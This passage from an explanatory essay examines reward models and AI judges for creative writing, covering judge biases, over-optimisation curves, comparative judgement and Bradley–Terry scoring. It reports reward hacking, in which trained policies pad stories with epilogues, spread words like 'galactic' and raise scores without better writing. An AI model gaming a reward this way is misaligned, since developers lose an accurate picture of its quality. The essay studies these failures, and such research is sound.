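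Reward models for whole stories need other kinds of labels. Xia and colleagues trained StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs, most of which no person had judged. Besides the pairs labelled by readership, about 30,000 paired a human story with an AI rewrite that had a deliberate flaw, such as a spoiled ending. In another 10,000, two models continued a story, and the one that had seen the human author's continuation was labelled the winner. An AI judge labelled most of the rest. The researchers checked the assumptions behind the rewrites and the continuations on 20 examples each.

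Their test asks a model to pick the best of four stories, so random guessing would score 25%. The better version of StoryReward scored 75.0% and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. The Writing Quality Reward Model scored 24.0%, perhaps because it was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, which have little plot to judge. Most existing reward models also did worse when a person wrote the best story and AI wrote the others.

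Four AI models ranked most of the stories in this test before people checked the result. AI verdicts also shaped the training data, so part of StoryReward's 75% may reflect agreement with other AI models. In a second, more convincing test, human annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. StoryReward's pick ranked below another reward model's pick less than 30% of the time.

### Five out of five

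Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared an AI judge with ordinary readers. They took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more. Then 115 people and the AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The table shows five of these qualities.

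| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers found the two sets nearly equal. The difference was statistically significant only for elaboration and authenticity, and both times it favoured the AI stories. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them, including creativity and originality. Meta's researchers have seen a similar preference for AI-written sections of scientific papers.

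This bias is better described as a preference for AI prose in general than as a "self-preference", the researchers' term, because Llama had written none of the stories. Its strength also varied by criterion. The judge's gap between the two sets was 0.10 on creativity, close to the readers' 0.11, but 0.70 on novelty, where the readers' gap was 0.15.

For training, the lack of variation in scores is a bigger problem than the bias. If every draft gets a 5, every draft's advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

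The judge's scores did vary on the human stories, so the researchers could check whether it ranked them as readers did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores correlated mostly with its elaboration scores, whereas readers' creativity scores correlated with their scores for novelty, originality and surprise.

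Each story in this comparison had only about 2.2 human ratings, and noise in the readers' averages pushes every correlation towards zero. Nine in ten readers were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the stories in machine translation. Noise is unlikely to be the only explanation, though, because the same readers' scores for elaboration agreed somewhat with the judge's.

The word "creative" may be part of the trouble. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested small judges from two model families at each stage of their training. They offered the judges a choice between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but every judge trained as an assistant failed when asked which was more creative, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Training also made the judges more sensitive to length and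 to which story came first, though it barely increased their preference for predictable prose. These models have only 7 billion parameters, a tenth of Llama's, so larger judges may not fail this way.

### How accurate could a judge be?

An accuracy of 68% sounds poor, but it can be close to the best possible. Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A to story B. A judge that picks A will agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen readers will agree with each other less often than that, because both must pick A or both must pick B:

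0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A small test of research reports gave almost exactly this result. According to *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared the same two reports agreed with each other 58% of the time, and GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. If experts in general agree 58% of the time, no judge can average more than 70% agreement with individual experts, even if the experts disagree more about some pairs than others. GPT-5.5 would then have almost no room to improve. But the test had only ten pairs and 50 human verdicts, so GPT-5.5's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

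The same reasoning makes it look less bad that the crowd workers chose LitBench's favourites only 56.4% of the time. The general readers who compared imitations of famous authors agreed with each other about 55% of the time. At that rate of agreement, no judge could match individual readers' choices more than about 66% of the time.

The ceiling is higher when the label pools many people's votes, because individual differences partly cancel out. But LitBench doesn't measure how predictable the votes are, so nobody can say whether 78% leaves room to gain five points or twenty. WritingPreferenceBench required two of three evaluators to agree, but two will always agree if all three have a preference. The required gap of one point does more to exclude toss-ups.

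A pooled ranking can also be a poor guide to what individual voters prefer. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on a public site for comparing chatbots. When the researchers estimated each person's ranking of the models with a Bradley–Terry model, it had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different method gave 0.43, so much of the apparent disagreement probably comes from estimating each person's ranking from few votes. But a correlation of 0.43 still means that individual rankings often differ substantially from the overall one.

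### Newer judges

Many of these failures come from old models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored the 73% on LitBench, dates from February 2025, and Llama 3.3 was far from the best judge available in 2026. Improvement has been fast in places, and the bias against expert-preferred text is not a permanent feature of AI judges. On the pairs of human and AI text where GPT-4o chose the expert-preferred text 7.5% of the time, o1 chose it 25.8% of the time and o3 67.7%, without any training on the task.

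The same three models scored 55.4%, 56.7% and 59.6% on the crowd's votes. Either those votes depend on something the models still miss, or the voters agree so little that there isn't much to predict. Developers are also still looking for better labels. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, adds human-written critiques to reward-model training, though its writing tests still include LitBench and the same crowd votes.

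Better judges will get closer to the maximum accuracy each set of labels allows, but the labels will still represent the same judgements. To score perfectly on LitBench, a judge would have to predict every preference of Reddit's users, including their preference against first-person narrators.

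## What happens to writing when a model is trained to raise its score?

A reward model that often matches readers' choices can be useful for comparing two large batches of stories and still be a bad target for training. It overrates some stories and underrates others, and averaging over a batch cancels most of these errors. But training pushes the writing model toward the stories with the highest scores, which tend to be overrated.

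### The best of a hundred drafts

Suppose scores and quality both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. A model writes 100 drafts, and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that draft is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score but only about 1.25 in quality.

To see where the rest of the lead comes from, treat the score as quality plus an independent error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case, which in simplified notation is:

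expected quality − mean quality = (score − mean score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

If the variance of quality (V_q) is 1 and the variance of the error (V_e) is 3, scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts then scores about 5 points above the mean. A quarter of that lead, 1.25 points, comes from quality, and the other 3.75 points come from error. Errors would typically shift the mean score of all 100 drafts by only 0.17 points.

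With 10,000 drafts, the highest-scoring one is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean in score and 1.93 in quality. The gap between score and quality is larger than it was with 100 drafts, but the writing is still better. Errors of this kind make the score misleading but don't make the writing worse.

Writing can get worse if the reward model wildly overrates a few drafts. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a trick that the model overrates, such as a grand closing speech, and these drafts are otherwise of average quality. A set of 100 drafts has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the winner's expected quality drops slightly, from 1.25 to 1.13. A set of 10,000 will include about ten, one of which will win, and expected quality falls to about 0.75.

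Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has much lighter tails. They proved that as a developer demands higher and higher scores, the expected quality of the drafts that pass falls back to that of a draft picked at random. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, expected quality keeps rising.

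The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't reliably prevent the score from rising without the writing getting better. A model that scores a million on one draft in ten thousand raises its average by 100 while hardly changing how it writes. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the scores an open reward model gave to 16,000 texts by a chatbot, so this worst case may be rare. But they also thought that the errors in real scores are probably not independent of quality.

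If errors do depend on quality, even bell curves can produce a decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where the wrong ones score lower on average but their scores vary more. If the averages are 1.5 points apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, its formula implies that the best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one after roughly 90 attempts. Erratic stories could come to outscore sound ones in the same way.

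### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation means raising a score past the point where quality stops improving. Gao and colleagues measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human judgements would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then used a small model's score either to pick the best of n answers or to train a policy, and checked the results with the gold model.

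They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, starting from zero, followed two formulas:

best of n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the small model's score keeps rising. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a d of about 1.9. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

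Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase in labels adds slightly less than the one before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

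Writing does not inevitably get worse when a model is trained to raise its score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a score that is always too high by the same amount. Such a score still ranks every draft correctly, so selecting drafts by it does no harm.

Most of this evidence comes from general questions, with one model judging another's answers in place of people. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write stories from about 12,400 Reddit prompts and raise its score from a LitBench reward model, which had learned from Reddit votes. The score rose throughout the run, but on a separate creative writing test the policy peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8. A single AI judge marked that test, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but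 some of the damage was visible without a judge.

### Longer answers

The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by grouping answers of similar length and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. On a set of general questions, training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained within the groups. On technical questions, 53% remained.

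They also trained a policy with a reward for length alone. In simulated comparisons on the general questions, its answers beat those of the untrained model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the real reward model.

The labels and the reward model seem to be the main cause of the bias towards length. Raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The reward model had learned little from those labels except length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation disappeared and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

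According to *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained on a single score for creative writing produced texts about 50% longer than those of a model trained on examples. Its texts also contained more than three times as much explanation and praise of their own merits.

Balanced labels don't always prevent padding. Fein and colleagues had removed the advantage of longer stories from LitBench, yet Baldo and colleagues repeatedly found padding in high-scoring drafts, including stories of more than 2,500 words that ran on through several epilogues. Perhaps a longer story has more room for whatever else raises the score.

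Newer reward models may also err in the other direction, by favoring concise answers. In a test on mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026), one such model chose the correct solution 84.9% of the time when it was the concise option and 71.0% of the time when it was the wordy option.

### A recognisable AI style

Many readers recognise the polished phrasing, hedging and tidy structure of chatbots. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked when in training this style appears. They had pairs of models continue the openings of human-written stories, essays, news articles, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the same model after post-training, which covers all the later stages, including training on human preferences.

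The AI detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. Neither machine authorship nor length can explain the gap, because models wrote both sets and the researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length. But detectors may have been trained mostly on chatbots' output, which would make them better at spotting text from chatbots than text from base models.

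The prompt accounts for part of the gap. The post-trained models received a chat instruction, while the base models received only raw text. In three pairs where both models received the same raw text, the gaps were 31, 51 and 90 percentage points.

Post-training therefore adds much of the style, but the study can't show that ratings are responsible. Developers also train models on example answers, safety rules and standard formats, and any of these could produce a uniform voice. Training data can also remove that voice. In the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, models trained further on one author's complete works wrote prose that Pangram almost never flagged as AI-written.

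Anand and colleagues also removed much of the style without retraining, by subtracting one pattern from the models' internal activity as they wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by more than 70 percentage points in seven of eleven models. But an AI judge rated the altered text less fluent and less relevant than the normal output, so subtracting the pattern seems to remove some of what makes these models useful as well as their style.

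### Less variety

Training for a score reduces variety even if the score is accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for a policy that perfectly balances reward against the drift penalty:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies each draft's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A reward model scored the elegy 3.5 and the black comedy only slightly lower, at 3.4. If the starting model wrote each half the time, the trained policy writes the elegy 73% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 0.02.

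Raters may add to this by preferring familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, compared chatbot answers that raters had marked as equally correct and found that raters tended to score an answer as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The paper models this bias as a bonus of α times the logarithm of the text's probability. Putting the bonus into the formula above raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, two equally good openings that the base model wrote in a ratio of 4 to 1 appear in a ratio of 16 to 1 after training.

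The Reddit-trained policy provides the clearest experimental evidence that a score can do this. By the end of training, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Either the voters really favoured space epics, or the reward model exaggerated a mild preference for them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in both cases the word spread because stories containing it scored higher.

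Models can also lose variety before they are trained on ratings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three stages of training. One lost most of its variety while imitating example answers, before any preference training, and the other lost it during preference training. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning typically kept 94% of the original variety. Even the models whose outputs became more similar in meaning still wrote stories that were logically distinct from one another.

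Variety also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with an estimated probability, they got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as when they asked for one. The trained models could still write less typical texts, but rarely did when asked for a single answer.

### Clearer prose, and whether readers trust it

AI can also make prose better for many readers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve paragraphs from papers on language processing. Twenty researchers in the field then compared originals with AI versions on a scale from 2 (strong preference for the human text) to −2 (strong preference for the AI version).

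| Quality | Mean preference |
|---|---|
| Clarity | −0.44 |
| Excitement | −0.25 |
| Authenticity | −0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.08 |

The AI versions did modestly better on clarity and excitement. On average, readers also trusted them slightly more, though that difference could be chance. But some readers clearly trusted the human versions more, while others strongly preferred the AI ones. GPT-3.5 also often deleted references when asked to improve a passage, which should worry a careful reader even if the new version sounds more confident.

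This study can't show that training on ratings made the prose clearer. Some of the prompts included requests for readability or coherence, which could account for much of the gain. All the edited versions came from one old model, and the study didn't include a version of it without preference training for comparison.

*HARPO* (2026) provides more direct evidence that this kind of training can make a model less reliable. Researchers trained a small model on a writing reward alone. Its creative writing score rose from 17% to 43%, and its hallucination rate, a measure of invented claims, rose from 7% to 24%. The reward may have favoured invention, or practice in creative writing may have been enough to cause the rise in hallucination. That rise could be harmless in an assistant for novelists but would be unacceptable in one for historians.

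### Repairs that keep a single score

The simplest way to reduce padding is to subtract points for length. Singhal and colleagues tried this on three sets of questions. On one, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but simulated judges preferred them to answers from a model trained without the penalty only 44% of the time. On the other two, training did not raise the reward.

Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened a small model's answers as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held. Training without the penalty had changed neither accuracy nor confidence. They argue that blocking one way to raise a score pushes the model towards another. For example, a story-writing model that loses points for epilogues might write more portentous dialogue instead.

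A stronger penalty for drift limits every change, including improvements. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, average length on the general questions fell from 230 to 120 tokens, but simulated judges preferred these answers to ordinary trained answers only 45% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, since quality at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. A developer could get a similar benefit by saving copies of the policy during training and keeping the best one, as judged by something other than the reward model.

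Training can also reward diversity directly. In 2025 John Joon Young Chung and colleagues trained story-writing models on comparisons between stories, giving more weight to a winning story if it differed from the others for the same prompt. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the variety of a collection of human stories, with quality similar to GPT-4o's. The method needs a numerical measure of difference, and a story can differ from the rest because it is original or because it makes no sense. The quality score has to separate these two cases, but its training data contains fewer examples of unusual stories than of ordinary ones.

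Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, combined a writing score with checks on explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The writing score came from a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons, and another language model did the checking. Averaging the two would let a stylish draft that ignores the word limit still come out ahead. So for each group of drafts, the researchers calculated a deduction large enough to put every draft that broke an instruction below the group's mean:

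deduction = (n·r_max + n·γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts, k is the number that broke an instruction, r_max is the highest score among those k, and γ is the required distance below the mean. Suppose three drafts score 8, 8 and 3, the second is too long, and γ is 1. The deduction is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2, or 4. The second draft's score drops to 4 and the group's mean to 5, so training discourages a draft it would otherwise have encouraged.

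The table shows the results for a model with 32 billion parameters. Claude scored the writing.

| Training reward | Writing quality | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Instruction checks only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

Training on the writing score alone made the prose better but longer, and the model followed fewer instructions. RLMR improved both writing quality and instruction following. However, it also discarded groups of drafts that gave the model little to learn from, such as those in which every draft scored very high. Without that step, writing quality was 7.34, so most of RLMR's advantage over the fixed average came from choosing better groups rather than from the deduction. Human judges preferred RLMR's texts to those of the writing-only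 model in 45.5% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses.

The checks hurt literary quality because they count a brilliant draft that runs ten words over the limit as a failure. They also cover only what the prompt spells out, so they miss faults that few people think to rule out, such as an unwanted mention of galaxies.

Baldo and colleagues tried to find such faults during training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of drafts, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and proposed a penalty. Another model then checked every new draft for the penalised habits. The policy peaked at 62.1 on the creative writing test and ended at 60.5, compared with 54.8 for training on the score alone. The model that proposed the penalties also marked the test, which may have inflated the result. In a parallel experiment on counselling, two other AI judges confirmed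 the benefit. There the team also retrained the reward model on examples of the faults, but the policy then exploited mostly different ones.

This method needs an extra judge for every draft and can catch a habit only after it has started to spread. The penalties can also be crude. One applies to characters who deliver long philosophical speeches, and another to invented societies that serve as an allegory for a single emotional lesson. Both are tiresome in story after story, but the judge sees only one story at a time, so it would also penalise the rare writer who does either well.

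## Do comparisons lose less than scores?

Penalties for padding or long speeches correct a reward model after it has learned the wrong thing. Developers can also change the question they ask people. Most already ask which of two stories is better rather than for a score.

Suppose a strict editor gives two stories 2 and 3, and a lenient editor gives the same stories 4 and 5. Both prefer the second story, so a comparison would record the same verdict from each. Alastair Pollitt, who promoted comparisons as a replacement for exam marks in Britain, wrote that the judge's own standard cancels out (recounted in Kimbell, 2021, *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*). It also doesn't matter if an editor never gives a 5, or grows harsher over an afternoon, as long as the editor judges both stories in a pair in the same mood. With ratings, these habits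 affect the scores. If only the lenient editor rates the weaker story and only the strict one rates the better story, the weaker story gets a 4 and the better one gets a 3.

Long texts are hard to compare. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) points out that Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who founded comparative judgement, used things people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples. Someone comparing two long stories has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up judging each against a private standard instead of against the other.

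### Comparing schoolwork

In 1927 Thurstone worked out how to turn comparisons into a scale. He assumed that a thing seems a little better or worse each time someone judges it, so people sometimes choose the weaker of two things, and do so more often when the two are close in quality. How often one is chosen over the other therefore indicates how far apart they are.

Pollitt brought the idea to school assessment. In a 2009 trial that Kimbell describes, 28 judges, mostly teachers, compared 357 portfolios of design work two at a time. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The resulting scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 units and a typical error of about 0.67, which gives:

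reliability = 1 − (error / standard deviation)² = 1 − (0.67 / 3)² ≈ 0.95

Whitehouse and Pollitt's *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Reliability for a single examiner marking English essays is more often around 0.6 or 0.7.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment suspected that the figures were too good. To save time, the software chose pairs with similar estimated scores. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared with others that have high estimates, and rarely with the weaker ones that might expose the mistake. Early luck can therefore spread the estimated scores further apart, which raises the reliability in the formula above.

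Bramley and Sylvia Vitello tested this on 150 English essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing. The adaptive figure fell to 0.84 when they used extra comparisons to correct the stretching. Yet the scores from random pairs predicted the students' other results slightly better. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reanalysed the data and found that the adaptive comparisons alone gave a higher reported reliability than all the comparisons combined, although more evidence should make scores more reliable.

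It is fairer to test reliability by having two separate panels judge the same work. Two panels' rankings of mathematics work correlated at about 0.86. For essays from the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma, the correlation was only 0.64, although the software reported a reliability of 0.95. According to Kimbell, the developers later made the software pair works that were further apart and run at least 15 rounds, and Bramley agreed that this would remove the inflation in reported reliability. Anyone who lets a program choose which drafts people compare risks the same inflation. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that nobody has proved that a common version of the method arrives at the right scores when earlier results determine the pairs.

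### Ratings and comparisons head to head

Comparative judgement also collects many more verdicts per essay than ordinary marking, so its success might have little to do with comparing. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher separated the effect of comparing from the effect of extra verdicts, using the same 150 essays for both methods. Students had written a diary entry or blog about changing their mind, a task fairly close to creative writing. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay, and 16 others had compared random pairs.

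The researchers replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, won by whichever essay had received the higher mark from a single examiner. They then turned both sets of comparisons into scores in the same way and checked how well each set of scores predicted the students' results elsewhere.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with English coursework | Correlation with English literature results |
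|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner's habits | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons reconstructed from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Real comparisons did no better than reconstructed ones. Comparing two essays side by side was quick, but it didn't improve judgement. The adjustment subtracts each examiner's average mark from their marks and divides the result by the standard deviation of those marks. Two adjusted marks predicted results at least as well as 13 comparisons and took less time.

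In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), examiners also made ratings more quickly, by placing each essay in a broad level on two criteria instead of deciding on an exact mark. Three such ratings per essay correlated at 0.71 with the students' marks on a similar essay, and would take about 157 hours for 1,000 essays. Comparisons needed about 304 hours to reach the same correlation. The saving in time is a firmer result than the differences in correlation between methods, because each method used different essays and those differences were not statistically significant.

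People without a shared scale seem to gain more from comparing. Crowd workers who graded students' short answers in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) were right 73% of the time when they sorted answers into categories and 86% when they compared them. Comparing can also help AI judges agree. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges' verdicts on advice correlated at 0.36 when they scored each piece separately and 0.71 when they compared it with a reference. The gain depends on the question, because their separate scores for general quality already correlated at 0.59.

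The case for comparisons is mostly practical. They suit annotators with little training, but experienced examiners can do as well with ratings once their scores are adjusted for how harshly each of them marks.

### From wins to scores

To train a policy, developers usually turn the comparisons back into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, follows from an assumption about odds. If readers prefer story A to story B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the model assumes that they prefer A to C by 3 × 2, or 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each story can have a score r, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

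ln(P / (1 − P)) = rA − rB

P is the probability that A beats B. Solving for it gives the usual form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If 75% of readers prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.10.

A reward model learns its scores by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss, which training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

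With a gap of 1.10 in A's favour, the loss is 0.29 when a reader picks A and 1.39 when a reader picks B. If three readers in four pick A, the average is 0.56. Equal scores would raise the average to 0.69. Doubling the gap would raise it to 0.65, because the added loss from readers who pick B would outweigh the reduction from those who pick A. The average loss is lowest when the gap matches the readers' actual split.

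The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. If people compare only stories written for the same prompt, adding five points to the scores for just one prompt also changes nothing. A story that scores 2 on one prompt may therefore be no better than a story that scores 1 on another. This doesn't harm training methods that subtract the mean score of each prompt's stories, but it matters to a developer who wants to pick the best stories from many prompts.

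### What the scores leave out

The output is still one number per story, so it has the problems of a single scale. *Howzat?* (2024), which used comparative judgement to evaluate hints for novice programmers, says the method's core assumption is that all the judges share an underlying ranking.

Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match any one of these results, the winner's score would have to be ln 2, or 0.69, higher than the loser's. But A can't score above B, B above C, and C above A. The model fits best by giving all three stories the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would think that readers had no preference, when there is a two-thirds majority in every pair.

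One person's choices can also be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them made circular choices. A reader who compares stories in pairs and picks whichever is better on two out of three qualities, such as plot, voice and ending, could easily do the same.

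Comparisons also leave out how strongly readers prefer one story to another. Suppose 60% of readers would rate story A 4 and story B 3, while the other 40% would rate A 1 and B 5. B has the higher mean rating, 3.8 to 2.8. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these readers' choices uses only the 60 to 40 split, so it puts A ahead by 0.41 in log-odds.

Ratings are better here if readers use the scale in roughly the same way. But ratings also let people gain influence by exaggerating, which comparisons prevent. Neither method is safer in general, because comparisons remove differences in how people use numbers by discarding information about how strongly they feel.

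### A hidden election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model does with such disagreements. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what mood they are in or how they understood the question. Its example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most users come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on users' comparisons would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out, which would do great harm to the few who need them.

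The researchers proved that standard training on comparisons ranks works by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule and here means a work's average chance of winning against the other works. When the loss is as low as possible, each work's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would lower the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores put works in order of how often they win.

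Suppose 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and readers compare every pair equally often.

| Story | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

Story A beats each of the others by a clear majority, but B gets the highest score. The scores predict that 58% of readers prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Without story C, A would have come first. A story's score can therefore depend on which weak stories are in the pool.

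An editor might well prefer this result, because B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of readers like A least. But developers who collect comparisons rarely set out to choose a voting rule, and this one has a known weakness. A reader who wants A to win can vote against B in every comparison, even when they think the other story is worse.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the problem disappears if readers' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every work. Comparisons then rank works in the same order as readers' average opinion of them. Stories that divide readers break this condition. They also proved that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, however many there are. Their theorems assume unlimited data and a separate score for every work, so a real reward model, which must generalise from limited data, will follow the Borda count only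 roughly.

They also tested the effect of combining answers to two different questions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help, a reward model trained on all the data scored the dangerous answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the judgements of harm. Comparisons of fiction could go wrong in the same way if some annotators judge craft and others judge feeling.

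### When neither story is better

Many comparisons force a choice. Walland and Benton allowed no ties, and Benton and Gallacher settled equal marks at random. If two stories are on a par, meaning neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, readers who have to choose may go by length or by which story came first. The reward model then learns that habit as if it were a literary preference.

Even if readers choose fairly in such cases, the scores can come out wrong. Suppose that, in Parfit's example of two poets and a novelist, readers split evenly when forced to choose between either poet and the Novelist, but 90% prefer the Second Poet to the First. No set of scores fits all three results. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit puts the Second Poet 0.58 above the Novelist and the First Poet 0.58 below. Those scores predict that 64% of readers prefer the Second Poet to the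 Novelist, though the real split is even.

Allowing ties recovers some of what a forced choice loses. If 100 readers split 50 to 50, half of them may love each story, or all 100 may find nothing to choose between them. Recording ties separates these cases. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to include them, by making the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie proportional to:

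exp(rA), exp(rB) and ν · exp((rA + rB) / 2)

Here ν reflects how readily people declare a tie. Ties are most likely when two scores are equal, so in this model a tie is still a sign that the scores are close. If both Poets are level with the Novelist, the Second Poet can't be well above the First.

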